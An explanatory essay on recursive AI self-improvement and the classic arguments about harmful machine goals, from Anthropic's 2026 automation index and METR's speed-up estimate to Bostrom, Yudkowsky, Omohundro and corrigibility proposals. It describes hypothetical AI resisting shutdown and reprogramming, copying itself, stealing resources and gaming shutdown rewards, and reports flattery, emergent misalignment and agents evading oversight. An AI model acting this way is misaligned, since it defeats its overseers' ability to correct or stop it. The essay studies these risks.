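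In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and it either led or collaborated closely on more than 90 per cent. None of the work reached AL5. Anthropic based the index on internal documents, including Slack messages, so the results depend on how someone classified each piece of work.

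The index also measures who does the research, not how fast it advances. A company could give machines a quarter of its research and progress no faster, if that quarter was the easy part.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Anthropic's data from August to late October, including results for unreleased models, and published its report on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and estimated very roughly that the use of AI accounted for 80 per cent of it.

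Anthropic's earlier figures were lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter essay on the report, thezvi writes that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, a common term for AI that improves AI. A later estimate was 1.7. METR got 1.9 from the same index of test results because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the findings already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic promised its own analysis of where it stood.

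The figure needs to be treated with care. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI tends to improve fastest, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap. That is sensible, but it means outsiders must take METR's judgement largely on trust.

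Even a clear doubling of speed would not show that a is above 1, because Anthropic's computing power and staff were also growing. The growth equation describes what the machines' own ability adds when everything else stays fixed.

### Is the loop strong enough?

The best attempt so far to answer this is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026). They take I to be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Their equivalent of a is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent, with labour and computing power fixed. Below 1 progress fizzles out, at 1 it is exponential, and above 1 it accelerates without outside help.

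In traditional industries such as farming and chip-making, the figure is well below 1, so steady progress requires more and more researchers. AI adds a second loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and the more capable AI then finds better algorithms. The economists estimated the strength of this loop by multiplying three quantities.

- The return on research. They assumed that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both tripled every year, which gives a value of 1.
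- The effect of efficiency on capability. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points.
- The effect of capability on research. This is the part nobody knows well. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

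For comparison, the economists took the 16-point rise between two Claude models, the first from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point, well short of the threshold, which would have required them to become roughly ten times as productive. The economists thought even the fourfold figure was very likely too high. But they also thought the effect of each point was growing, so they did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

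This result is less secure than it looks. The paper takes its tripling of algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study, but it also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole development process. Using that estimate roughly doubles the return on research and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, below the 9 per cent that the engineers' reports imply. But a survey of technical workers found that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which implies at most 4 per cent and is below both thresholds. In a note that METR (2026) published before the September version of the paper, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

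Slow parts of the process could still hold back the fast ones. Suppose building a model requires two kinds of computation that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 per cent, and making it free cuts it by half. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other kind too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of the code. Experiments may be another constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. Yudkowsky and colleagues raised the possibility that plenty of spare hardware would be available once someone found the right program. The estimate counts against this, since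 developers already use their computers heavily in the search for that program.

Still, METR reported no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. Its researchers had changed their minds about such obstacles several times during the work and were not confident in this conclusion.

Progress might also accelerate in only some fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Machines can practise mathematics or programming against automatic checks, but no such checks exist for judgement or long-term planning. Machines might therefore become superb at designing algorithms without becoming superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, at least for a while. A breakthrough in learning methods could still extend the gains to other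 fields.

### One project or many

In September 2026, Burtsev applied the physicist's question about neutrons to AI research in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which bears directly on Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky. Burtsev defines a reproduction number for AI research as the productivity that an improvement feeds back into later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If the number is above one, gains grow from one generation of models to the next.

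Burtsev found that a group of laboratories can produce more than one further improvement from each improvement, even when no laboratory could do so alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Each laboratory's gains would die out in isolation. With both laboratories counted, each improvement leads to 1.1 more, so the gains grow. Hanson had treated such leaks as protection against one project dominating the rest. They may well be, but in this model they can also cause the acceleration.

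He also found that the delay between models limits how fast they can improve. However much effort a laboratory puts in, a gain has to be built into a new model before it can help produce the next gain. With a reproduction number of two and six months between models, the gains double every six months at best. An explosion within days would need a system that can improve itself without a long training run, or one that finds a way to make training much shorter.

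*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the rest of the economy. In its model, more capable AI raises output, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. This rise is fast but depends on many industries, so it does not fit neatly with either side of the 2008 debate.

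So far, the speed of improvement supports Hanson's view. Anthropic took about a year to double its pace of progress, with thousands of people and enormous purchases of computing power, and METR's interviewees said that research still advanced mainly through AI helping people. The improvements have been numerous and many were small, much as Hanson predicted.

If METR is right that AI accounts for most of the speed-up, that supports Yudkowsky, because the output of AI research is feeding back into AI research in a way that never happened with Engelbart's tools. Secrecy also supports his view that the gains could stay within one project. The acceleration is clearest in models that Anthropic has kept to itself, and its redactions are meant to prevent the kind of leak that Hanson's argument relied on. But no laboratory has yet left the others behind through self-improvement, and a twofold speed-up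 at one company falls far short of one project taking over the world.

Neither man's scenario included the long middle stage that has since arrived, in which large numbers of AI agents work under human supervision at a company that sells much the same system to the public. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at any one time in August. People can monitor weaker machines before stronger ones exist, but software does most of the monitoring. Mint reports that Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for closer review, and that about 50 of those reach a person.

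An intelligence explosion might not be obvious when it starts. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. Burtsev's model suggests one reason, since growth just above the threshold looks almost the same as growth just below it. Fermi knew which side of the threshold his reactor was on because he had calculated it beforehand, but AI developers still disagree about which numbers to use in such a calculation.

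## Why a capable machine might pursue harmful goals

Rapid self-improvement does not by itself make a machine harmful, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky needed a separate argument about its goals. They thought builders could easily give a machine a goal that sounded harmless, and that a capable enough machine would do enormous damage in achieving it.

### The calculator and the paperclips

In a 2002 example, Bostrom imagined a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem. It turns the solar system into a calculator and kills the person who asked. Bostrom described the builders' mistake as raising a subgoal to the status of a supergoal. These are older terms for an instrumental goal and a final goal.

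Suppose an engineer asks a machine to solve a problem because she needs the answer to design a bridge. The answer is a subgoal for her, and everything else she cares about limits what she will do to get it. She would not demolish the town to make the calculation more reliable. If the machine's only final goal is to solve the problem, it has no such limits, and the town, the bridge and the engineer affect its choices only if they help or hinder the calculation.

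One calculation could use up a solar system because some problems have no end, and a machine can always recheck its answer to a finite one. Burden recounts a later example in which a machine has to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down. It can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps recounting and has a reason to turn the planet into counting equipment.

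The paperclip example first appeared in a short paper by Bostrom (2003), *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In it, a machine's goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. The machine improves itself to get more of them, resists attempts to divert it, and converts "first all of Earth and then increasing portions of space" into factories (quoted in Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein's paperclips*). Bostrom chose a silly goal to make the point that a machine could be extremely intelligent without wanting anything a person would want.

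He also warned again that a small group might control the first superintelligence. If its builders left out what *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calls "the supergoal of philanthropy", it could work exactly as they intended and still harm everyone else.

Both examples show that a trivial goal would be disastrous if a sufficiently powerful machine pursued it without limit, but not that anyone would build such a machine. A real paperclip company wants to make profits, keep customers and avoid lawsuits, and it would presumably try to build some of these aims into the machine. Yudkowsky tried to explain why such attempts might fail.

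### Imagining the wrong kind of mind

Yudkowsky (2006) thought the greatest danger of AI was that people would conclude too early that they understood it. He reasoned that few people would knowingly press a button that destroyed the world, but they might press it if they felt sure it did something else. This argument appeared in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book that Bostrom co-edited, published in 2008.

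Yudkowsky blamed much of this false confidence on anthropomorphism, or expecting human traits in things that are not human. People predict one another by imagining themselves in each other's place. This works because human brains are built alike, which he explained with genetics. If an adaptation needs ten genes and each is present in half the population, only one person in 1,024 will have all ten. Complex adaptations can therefore evolve only when nearly everyone already has the parts, which is why people in every known culture feel anger, fear and joy. The method has no such basis for predicting a mind that did not evolve alongside human ones.

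People imagine nonhuman minds as human-like even when they know better. Yudkowsky cited a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God can be in many places at once. Yet when the subjects retold stories about God saving people from drowning, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors covering the whole Earth, and made the same mistake, though less often.

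Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny circle inside a slightly larger one for all biological life, and engineers could design minds anywhere on the rest of the map. Two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. He concluded that nobody can predict what an AI will do just from knowing that it is intelligent. He compared assuming otherwise to the mistake of biologists before the 1960s, who expected natural selection to produce pleasant results because they would have chosen such results themselves.

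The map of possible minds does not show which ones engineers will build. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and warned against predictions about all AIs, such as that they will send robot armies or that they will cure cancer. He thought the task was to find one particular design that people had solid reasons to expect would have good effects.

### From ability to motive

Yudkowsky described a common mistake that he called the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy". Someone observes that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, without considering whether the machine would have a motive to bake them.

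The fallacy can occur in hopeful arguments as well as fearful ones. A superintelligence could develop medicines that save millions of lives, but this is a reason to build one only if it would choose to. Likewise, being able to overpower humanity doesn't mean that it would. Yudkowsky found the same fallacy in the claim that safe AI is impossible because a clever machine could rewrite any rule in its own program. The machine might well be able to rewrite its goals, but it would need a motive to do so. He said he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't currently want people to die.

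Later in the chapter he loosely divided failures into two categories. In a philosophical failure, the builders make what they intended, but it was the wrong thing to make. His example was a programmer who believes that communism will make everyone happy and builds an AI to implement it. An intelligent machine could correct its programmers' factual mistakes, such as believing that the Sun goes round the Earth. It would not correct this one, because communism is now its goal rather than a belief about how to make people happy. The programmer has made the same mistake as the people with the calculator by specifying the means instead of the end.

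In a technical failure, the program does not do what its builders think it does. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about the United States Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classified another 100 photographs that they had kept back for testing. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

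Yudkowsky warned that the story may be apocryphal, since he could not find a first-hand report. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) later documented the same kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program to play a video game in which the coin it had to collect always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often skilfully avoided every obstacle, ran past the coin and stopped at the right-hand end. It had kept its ability but was using it for a goal its trainers never intended.

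### The exchange with Bill Hibbard

Yudkowsky's main example of a technical failure was a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard rejected fixed rules of conduct for robots because rules are ambiguous, and he worried that a machine would look for loopholes like a superintelligent lawyer. He wanted machines to love people instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then build this recognition permanently into more intelligent machines as the basis of their values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

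Hibbard himself warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because the machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any interests of their own.

Yudkowsky asked what a machine trained to seek smiles would do once it was powerful. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Later it might find that tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces also count as smiles according to its training, and fill the galaxy with them. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection in a May 2003 mailing-list discussion, which Hibbard quoted in his answer. In that version, the machine produced quintillions of tiny mannequins.

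Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about the draft by email in June 2006. On 5 June Hibbard complained that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would certainly not mistake a tiny picture for a person. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they describe a machine that is clever enough to control a galaxy but can't tell a face from a drawing. He also said that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards, with one primitive kind of neural network. Reinforcement learning is a general framework that separates a system's motives from its means of achieving them, and Hibbard had not committed to any particular algorithm.

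Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that the tank problem affects learning from labelled examples in general, whatever the network. In a longer email on 12 June, he explained that telling two things apart is different from sorting them as someone wishes. Any computer can distinguish a photograph of a smiling woman from a drawing of a smiley face. Whether both belong under "smile" depends on what the person sorting them wants, which neither picture shows.

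Many different rules can fit the same training examples. There are 16 possible pictures made of four squares that are each black or white, and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort those pictures into "yes" and "no". If a trainer labels ten of them, the other six can still be sorted in 2⁶, or 64, ways. With real photographs the number is far larger. A learning program has to select one rule, usually a simpler one, and it may not be the rule the trainer intended. More computing power does not remove the ambiguity. In Yudkowsky's view, a neural network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake about the tanks if it had seen only the same photographs.

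Hibbard answered on 15 June that people agree widely about which things are human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if its trainers rewarded it for doing so. He had already changed his proposal along these lines in 2004, so that the machine keeps learning what human happiness is from people's agreement and a second process learns how to bring it about. He told Yudkowsky that he no longer supported the permanent recognition in his 2001 proposal, and asked him to criticise a stronger design. This design would, for example, count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that the machine had no reason to kill miserable people. That rule would, though, give the machine a strong reason to keep people alive against their will. Yudkowsky thought the new version had the same problem, and that the machine might now cover the galaxy with tiny loudspeakers that say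 "Yes! Good job!"

Hibbard was largely right that AI could learn to recognize human happiness. Modern AI systems learn human categories from huge amounts of text and images, and they do not confuse a smiley face with a happy person. But understanding what people mean by happiness is different from having it as a goal. Yudkowsky argued that engineers do not hand their code to an AI that corrects it and gives it back, because the AI is the code. It may understand that its builders meant something else and still have no reason to do what they meant.

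Hibbard's revised proposal also resembles how companies later trained their products, and the results give some support to both men. Training on people's approval has produced systems that are mostly helpful. But in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main models, because it flattered users too much. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward for users' thumbs-up ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Users had rewarded agreeable answers, so the model learned to give them. OpenAI was able to reverse this minor failure within days because the model had no power to prevent it.

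### Omohundro's drives

Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's examples each involve a particular bad goal, but the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal would cause trouble. He developed the idea in 2007 and presented it at a conference the following year. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

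Suppose the robot's only final goal is to win as many games as possible. It can foresee the results of its actions, and it always chooses the action with the most expected wins. It expects to win 1,000 games a year for ten years, or 10,000 in all.

1. Self-preservation. The owner plans to unplug the robot after one year, which would leave it with 1,000 wins. If preventing this costs 100 games' worth of effort, the robot can expect 9,900 wins, so it prevents it. It needs no fear of death. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text from Omohundro's website, adds that copies in different places would protect it further, because the loss of one would matter less.
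2. Goal preservation. The owner offers to reprogram the robot to play draughts. The robot judges this offer by its present goal. A draughts robot would win no chess games, so the change looks as bad as being unplugged. Omohundro expected nearly all such systems to protect their utility functions, meaning the scale on which they rank outcomes. They would also protect the way they measure success. A robot that wants to win games gains nothing by typing a million into its win counter.
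3. Resources. More computing power would let the robot search more moves, and more money would buy chess books and tutors. Since nothing in its goal refers to other people's property, it has no objection in principle to stealing.
4. Self-improvement. Suppose the robot could spend its first year redesigning itself and then win 2,000 games a year instead of 1,000. It would win 18,000 games in the remaining nine years, against 10,000 if it changed nothing. It would redesign itself, and take care that the new version still wanted to win at chess.

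The same reasoning would apply to goals other than chess, such as curing cancer. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic, but that some members of his audiences had stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

The argument holds only if the robot understands that it can be unplugged, cares about wins in later years, has some way to interfere, and expects to gain by interfering. If its owner would probably catch it and destroy it at once, it does better to cooperate. A weak machine may therefore behave well for reasons that disappear when it becomes strong. Some goals also have unusual consequences. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a machine whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and one that destroys itself so that a more capable machine with the same goal can take over.

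Designers could try to take the special precautions Omohundro mentions by making shutdown acceptable to the machine, but this is difficult. Burden describes a result by Soares and colleagues that every value designers might assign to shutdown causes a problem. Suppose the machine expects to score 10 points from its normal work. If shutdown is worth 0 points, it resists. If shutdown is worth 20, it misbehaves until somebody presses the button. If shutdown is also worth 10, the machine seems indifferent, but it can gamble on a plan that scores 20 or 0 with equal probability, and get itself shut down for 10 points whenever the plan fails. This averages 15 points, so it prefers the gamble to normal work.

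The most direct objection to Omohundro's chess example comes from Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), which argues that a program's goal has no meaning outside the search space in which its designers defined it. A chess program searches through possible board positions. None of them includes a plug, a bank account or another computer, so the program will never consider these things, however much computing power it gets.

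This is correct about Deep Blue, and it shows that ability at a task does not by itself produce these drives. But it does not apply to a system that plans in the wider world. An AI agent that can read email, run programs and spend money can take actions that affect its own operation, and it has information about those actions. Omohundro's argument concerns that kind of system, although his opening chess example confused some people.

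### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom brought these arguments together as two general claims. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He defined intelligence, in a passage Burden quotes, as "something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general". Intelligence in this sense is the ability to find means to a goal, so the same planning skill could help someone run a hospital or commit fraud.

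The thesis is a reply to people who expect a superintelligence to be wise enough to abandon a stupid goal. Bostrom had accepted in 2003 that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human philosophers, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning. But it might work out correctly what is right and still have the goal of making paperclips, much as a con artist can understand what his victims want without caring whether they get it. Some philosophers disagree because they think anyone who truly understands a moral truth must feel some motivation to act on it. If they are right, a machine with perfect moral understanding would not be indifferent to morality, though it might still be dangerous before it reached that understanding.

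The second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's list was close to Omohundro's and included self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He stated the claim more cautiously than Omohundro, because what is useful depends on the agent's circumstances.

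Each thesis addresses a weakness in the other. Orthogonality alone would allow a superintelligence with an odd goal that affects nobody, such as counting blades of grass. Convergence implies that even this machine would have reason to acquire more computers and avoid being switched off. Convergence alone would leave open the hope that every superintelligence ends up with good final goals, but orthogonality means that this isn't guaranteed.

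Even together, the theses do not establish how likely a harmful goal is. Orthogonality implies that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but not that people trying to build a helpful machine would often produce one by accident. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* also objects that such examples rely on a strange definition of intelligence. In everyday speech, someone who destroys the world to make paperclips is not intelligent. That is a fair point about the word, but the machine would be just as dangerous if its ability were called something else.

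### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who co-edited the volume containing Omohundro's paper, had criticised this step of the argument two years before Bostrom's theses appeared. He had worked with the Singularity Institute and knew it well. In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he attacked the view that anyone who built an advanced AI without proof that it was safe would very probably end the human race.

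Goertzel agreed that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, but he argued that developers would not pick one at random. They would design a system with roughly human values in mind and teach it as it grew, and he saw no strong reason to think that small errors in those values would lead to disaster. He also doubted that an early system would improve itself too fast for its makers to react. He complained that the Institute had never set out its argument carefully in one place. He expected researchers to learn more about safety by building and studying early systems than by theory alone.

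His point about random minds is a good one, and it weakens any argument that infers the likelihood of disaster directly from the range of possible minds Yudkowsky described. But Yudkowsky had an answer in the tank story. Training selects systems by their behavior rather than at random, but systems with different goals can behave identically during training. Good intentions and careful teaching narrow the range of goals a system might have, but they don't show the trainers which goals it has.

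The dispute about small errors is harder to settle. People with somewhat different values usually manage to live together, but they have roughly equal power and depend on one another. A small difference in values might matter much more if one party could ignore everyone else. Developers' room for error therefore depends partly on how fast one system could get ahead, which Goertzel and Yudkowsky also disagreed about.

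### Do real systems maximise anything?

A more basic doubt is whether advanced AI would have a fixed goal. Omohundro's robot always picks the action with the highest expected score. Burden points out that people, the most generally intelligent beings known, do not obviously behave this way. They act out of anger or habit, and they change their minds about what they want. Human-level intelligence therefore does not require maximising a score, though doing so might still be normal for machines.

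Many AI systems learn by a process that raises a score. The word "goal" can mean either that score or what the finished system pursues, and the two need not match. Evolution, for example, selected people for having descendants, yet many people use contraception. A trained system might have a single goal, a jumble of habits, or different goals depending on how someone words the request.

This objection weakens the extreme examples most. Only a machine whose goal is ever more paperclips, or ever more certainty, has a reason to use up a planet. A machine whose goal is a reasonable supply would stop much earlier. The argument for self-preservation doesn't require an unlimited goal, because any system that works persistently towards a result has some reason to avoid interruption until it gets there. It may also have competing reasons to accept interruption, such as a learned habit of obeying people.

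Recent experiments have begun to test whether AI models choose like agents with a utility function. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and checked whether the choices fitted a single ranking. More capable models were more consistent, so their choices looked more like those of such an agent. But in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences models express can change with the format of the question. Consistent survey answers are also much weaker evidence of a utility function than consistent action over months would be.

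In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to programming. About a fifth of its answers were hostile or harmful, and some said that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. When the user in the examples instead asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the training did not have this effect.

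The experiment supports Yudkowsky's claim that trainers cannot easily tell from their examples what a system will learn. The researchers trained the model only to write bad code, but it developed something more like a bad character. The result fits poorly with his map of alien minds, however, because the model did not acquire a goal as remote from human concerns as paperclips. It behaved like a villain from the human writing on which OpenAI had trained it, and its behavior depended on the reason given for the code, as a human reader's reaction would. Systems that learn from human text may start much nearer to human minds than Yudkowsky expected in 2006, but they could still be dangerous, as plenty of people are.

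It also casts doubt on the idea that AI systems will try to preserve their goals, at least for current models. A few thousand training examples were enough to change this model's behaviour broadly, and the model did nothing to prevent the change. AI agents have sometimes evaded human oversight while carrying out a task, as Omohundro's argument would predict, but researchers often cannot tell whether the agents were pursuing a stable goal or imitating human behaviour.

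## Friendly AI and the plan to build it first

Yudkowsky spent several years trying to hasten superintelligence before he became known for warning about it. For years after he concluded that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, his institute still planned to build one. He thought somebody would build one anyway, so he wanted a careful group to do it first.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

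Around 2000, Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He later recalled reasoning that a superintelligence would probably discover what is truly valuable, if anything is. If nothing is, a world in which the machine kills everyone is no worse than this one. Either way, he saw no reason to delay building one. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis answers the first half of this argument. As for the second half, people who doubt that objective moral truths exist still have good reason not to want to be killed.

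He also feared that people would destroy themselves before the machine arrived. *Is Rushing Friendly AI Our Best Hope of Preventing Grey Goo* quotes an early forecast in which he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance. He thought 2020 was a realistic date for a self-improving AI but expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. This was why, he explained, "I'm not being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept". In 2000 he predicted that his institute would succeed within five to twenty years, and probably in eight to ten.

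Nobody has dated Yudkowsky's change of mind exactly. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* spreads it over 2000 to 2003, and Yudkowsky and Ruby, in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, put the last step in 2003. Yudkowsky admitted in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he was unsure of the order of events, let alone the year. If he had to choose one moment, he wrote, it would be when he fully understood the idea of an optimization process, which steers the world towards a narrow range of outcomes. Natural selection, for example, produces eyes and wings without any moral sense.

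Yudkowsky seems to have given up two beliefs at different times. By June 2001 he no longer expected a superintelligence to be good by default, but he still believed he knew roughly how to make one good. He lost that confidence in late 2002 or 2003. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes realising that he had to stop and say "I don't know how to do this yet". Burden finds it unclear when the institute stopped trying to speed up advanced AI and turned to its dangers.

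### A goal system open to correction

In 2001 most proposals for safe machines resembled the laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which forbid a robot to harm a human. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, rejected this approach. He thought people wanted unbreakable rules because they imagined an AI with a hidden desire to dominate. He argued that a machine would have no reason to have that desire unless somebody put it there, and that a superintelligence that wanted to get around a rule would find a way. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost", he wrote. He also wanted programmers to be able to correct their mistakes, and an unbreakable rule would preserve any mistake made in writing it.

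His alternative was a machine that treats its stated goals as evidence about what its programmers were trying to describe. Suppose engineers tell a traffic-control machine to keep the cars moving. The machine considers it 80 per cent likely that they meant exactly this, and 20 per cent likely that they wanted people to arrive safely. It then sends cars through a crossing full of schoolchildren, and an engineer stops it. Someone who cared only about moving cars would do that perhaps one time in twenty, and someone who cared about safety nine times in ten. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

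(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82

The machine now assigns an 82 per cent probability to the engineers having wanted safety. It accepts the correction because it learns more about the goal it was already trying to serve, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would resist an engineer's attempt to change its goal because it would then win fewer games.

Yudkowsky wanted the machine to examine the reasons behind its programmers' statements as well, so that it could eventually improve on their moral thinking. It would also examine where its goals came from, and would have grounds to discard any it traced to a typing error or a programmer's prejudice.

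He added a brake for very fast self-improvement, which he called a controlled ascent. In his example, the machine values each step of growth at +1,000 until it has made 50,000 improvements that no programmer has looked at. The value then drops to −100, so the machine stops seeking growth and calls the programmers. At 51,000 it drops to −10,000, and the machine puts itself into stasis until they arrive. The brake is one of the machine's own goals, so the machine has no motive to defeat it.

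The design depends on the machine's first method of learning from people. If that method is wrong, more evidence may only make the machine more confident in a bad goal. The exchange with Hibbard raised the same difficulty. Correction also becomes less useful to the machine as its confidence grows. A machine that is 82 per cent confident can still learn a lot from an engineer who objects, but at 99.99 per cent it may conclude that the engineer is mistaken and carry on.

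Armstrong tried a narrower method in *Utility Indifference* (2010), a technical report from Bostrom's institute. Suppose a machine expects 100 points if it keeps its present goal, but only 30 if its owners replace that goal. Armstrong's method gives the machine 70 extra points when the goal changes, so the machine gains nothing by preventing the change. If the machine expects 150 points from the new goal, the method subtracts 50, so the machine gains nothing by provoking the change either.

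The designers have to calculate this compensation at the moment of the change. If they fix it in advance, the machine can profit from gambling, as in Soares and colleagues' shutdown example. But even a correctly indifferent machine has no reason to repair a broken off switch, or to build one into any new machines it designs.

### Regulation, computing power and rival projects

*Creating Friendly AI* ends with a policy chapter, in which Yudkowsky opposed both regulation and Joy's proposal to give up the technology. He thought frightened people would choose badly between dangers. They might reject a plan with a 20 per cent risk of disaster for one with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk and a 95 per cent chance of running a 90 per cent risk. The overall risk of the second plan is about 86 per cent.

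Joy had written that we must relinquish these technologies. Yudkowsky objected mainly that no "we" could decide this for the whole world. If the democracies stopped, he argued, computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach of other governments, then small factions, and finally a lone hacker in a basement. He asked anyone who thought they could halt computing worldwide to abolish nuclear weapons first, as a test.

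Yudkowsky opposed regulation because he expected legislators to choose the wrong rules. No court could establish whether programmers had been honest with themselves about a machine's goals, whereas an inspector can check whether a nanomachine encrypts its blueprint. He compared such a law to one requiring well-organised code, since programmers who don't understand the idea would write code that only looks organised. He also thought the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle the problem well. A review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and it would hinder the others. He preferred informal pressure from other researchers and direct support for the projects he favoured.

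Hibbard disagreed, arguing in *SIAI critique* that the corporations and governments that paid for the largest AIs would decide those AIs' values, whatever the researchers wanted, and that only a broad political movement could protect the public. This is a strong reply, because a brilliant researcher can understand a danger and still have an employer who wants to go ahead. Yudkowsky's forecast about the basement hacker also looks wrong so far, because the leading developers need enormous amounts of hardware, which a government could find and count.

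Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI built soon after computers first became powerful enough for it, because he thought better computers would make AI easier to build but no easier to make safe. He pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line falling slowly toward a row of peaks, one for each project. AI arrives when the line touches the highest peak. If that happens early, the builders will be exceptionally able people who can probably manage Friendliness too, but once computers are far more powerful, people who could never solve the safety problem will be able to build an AI.

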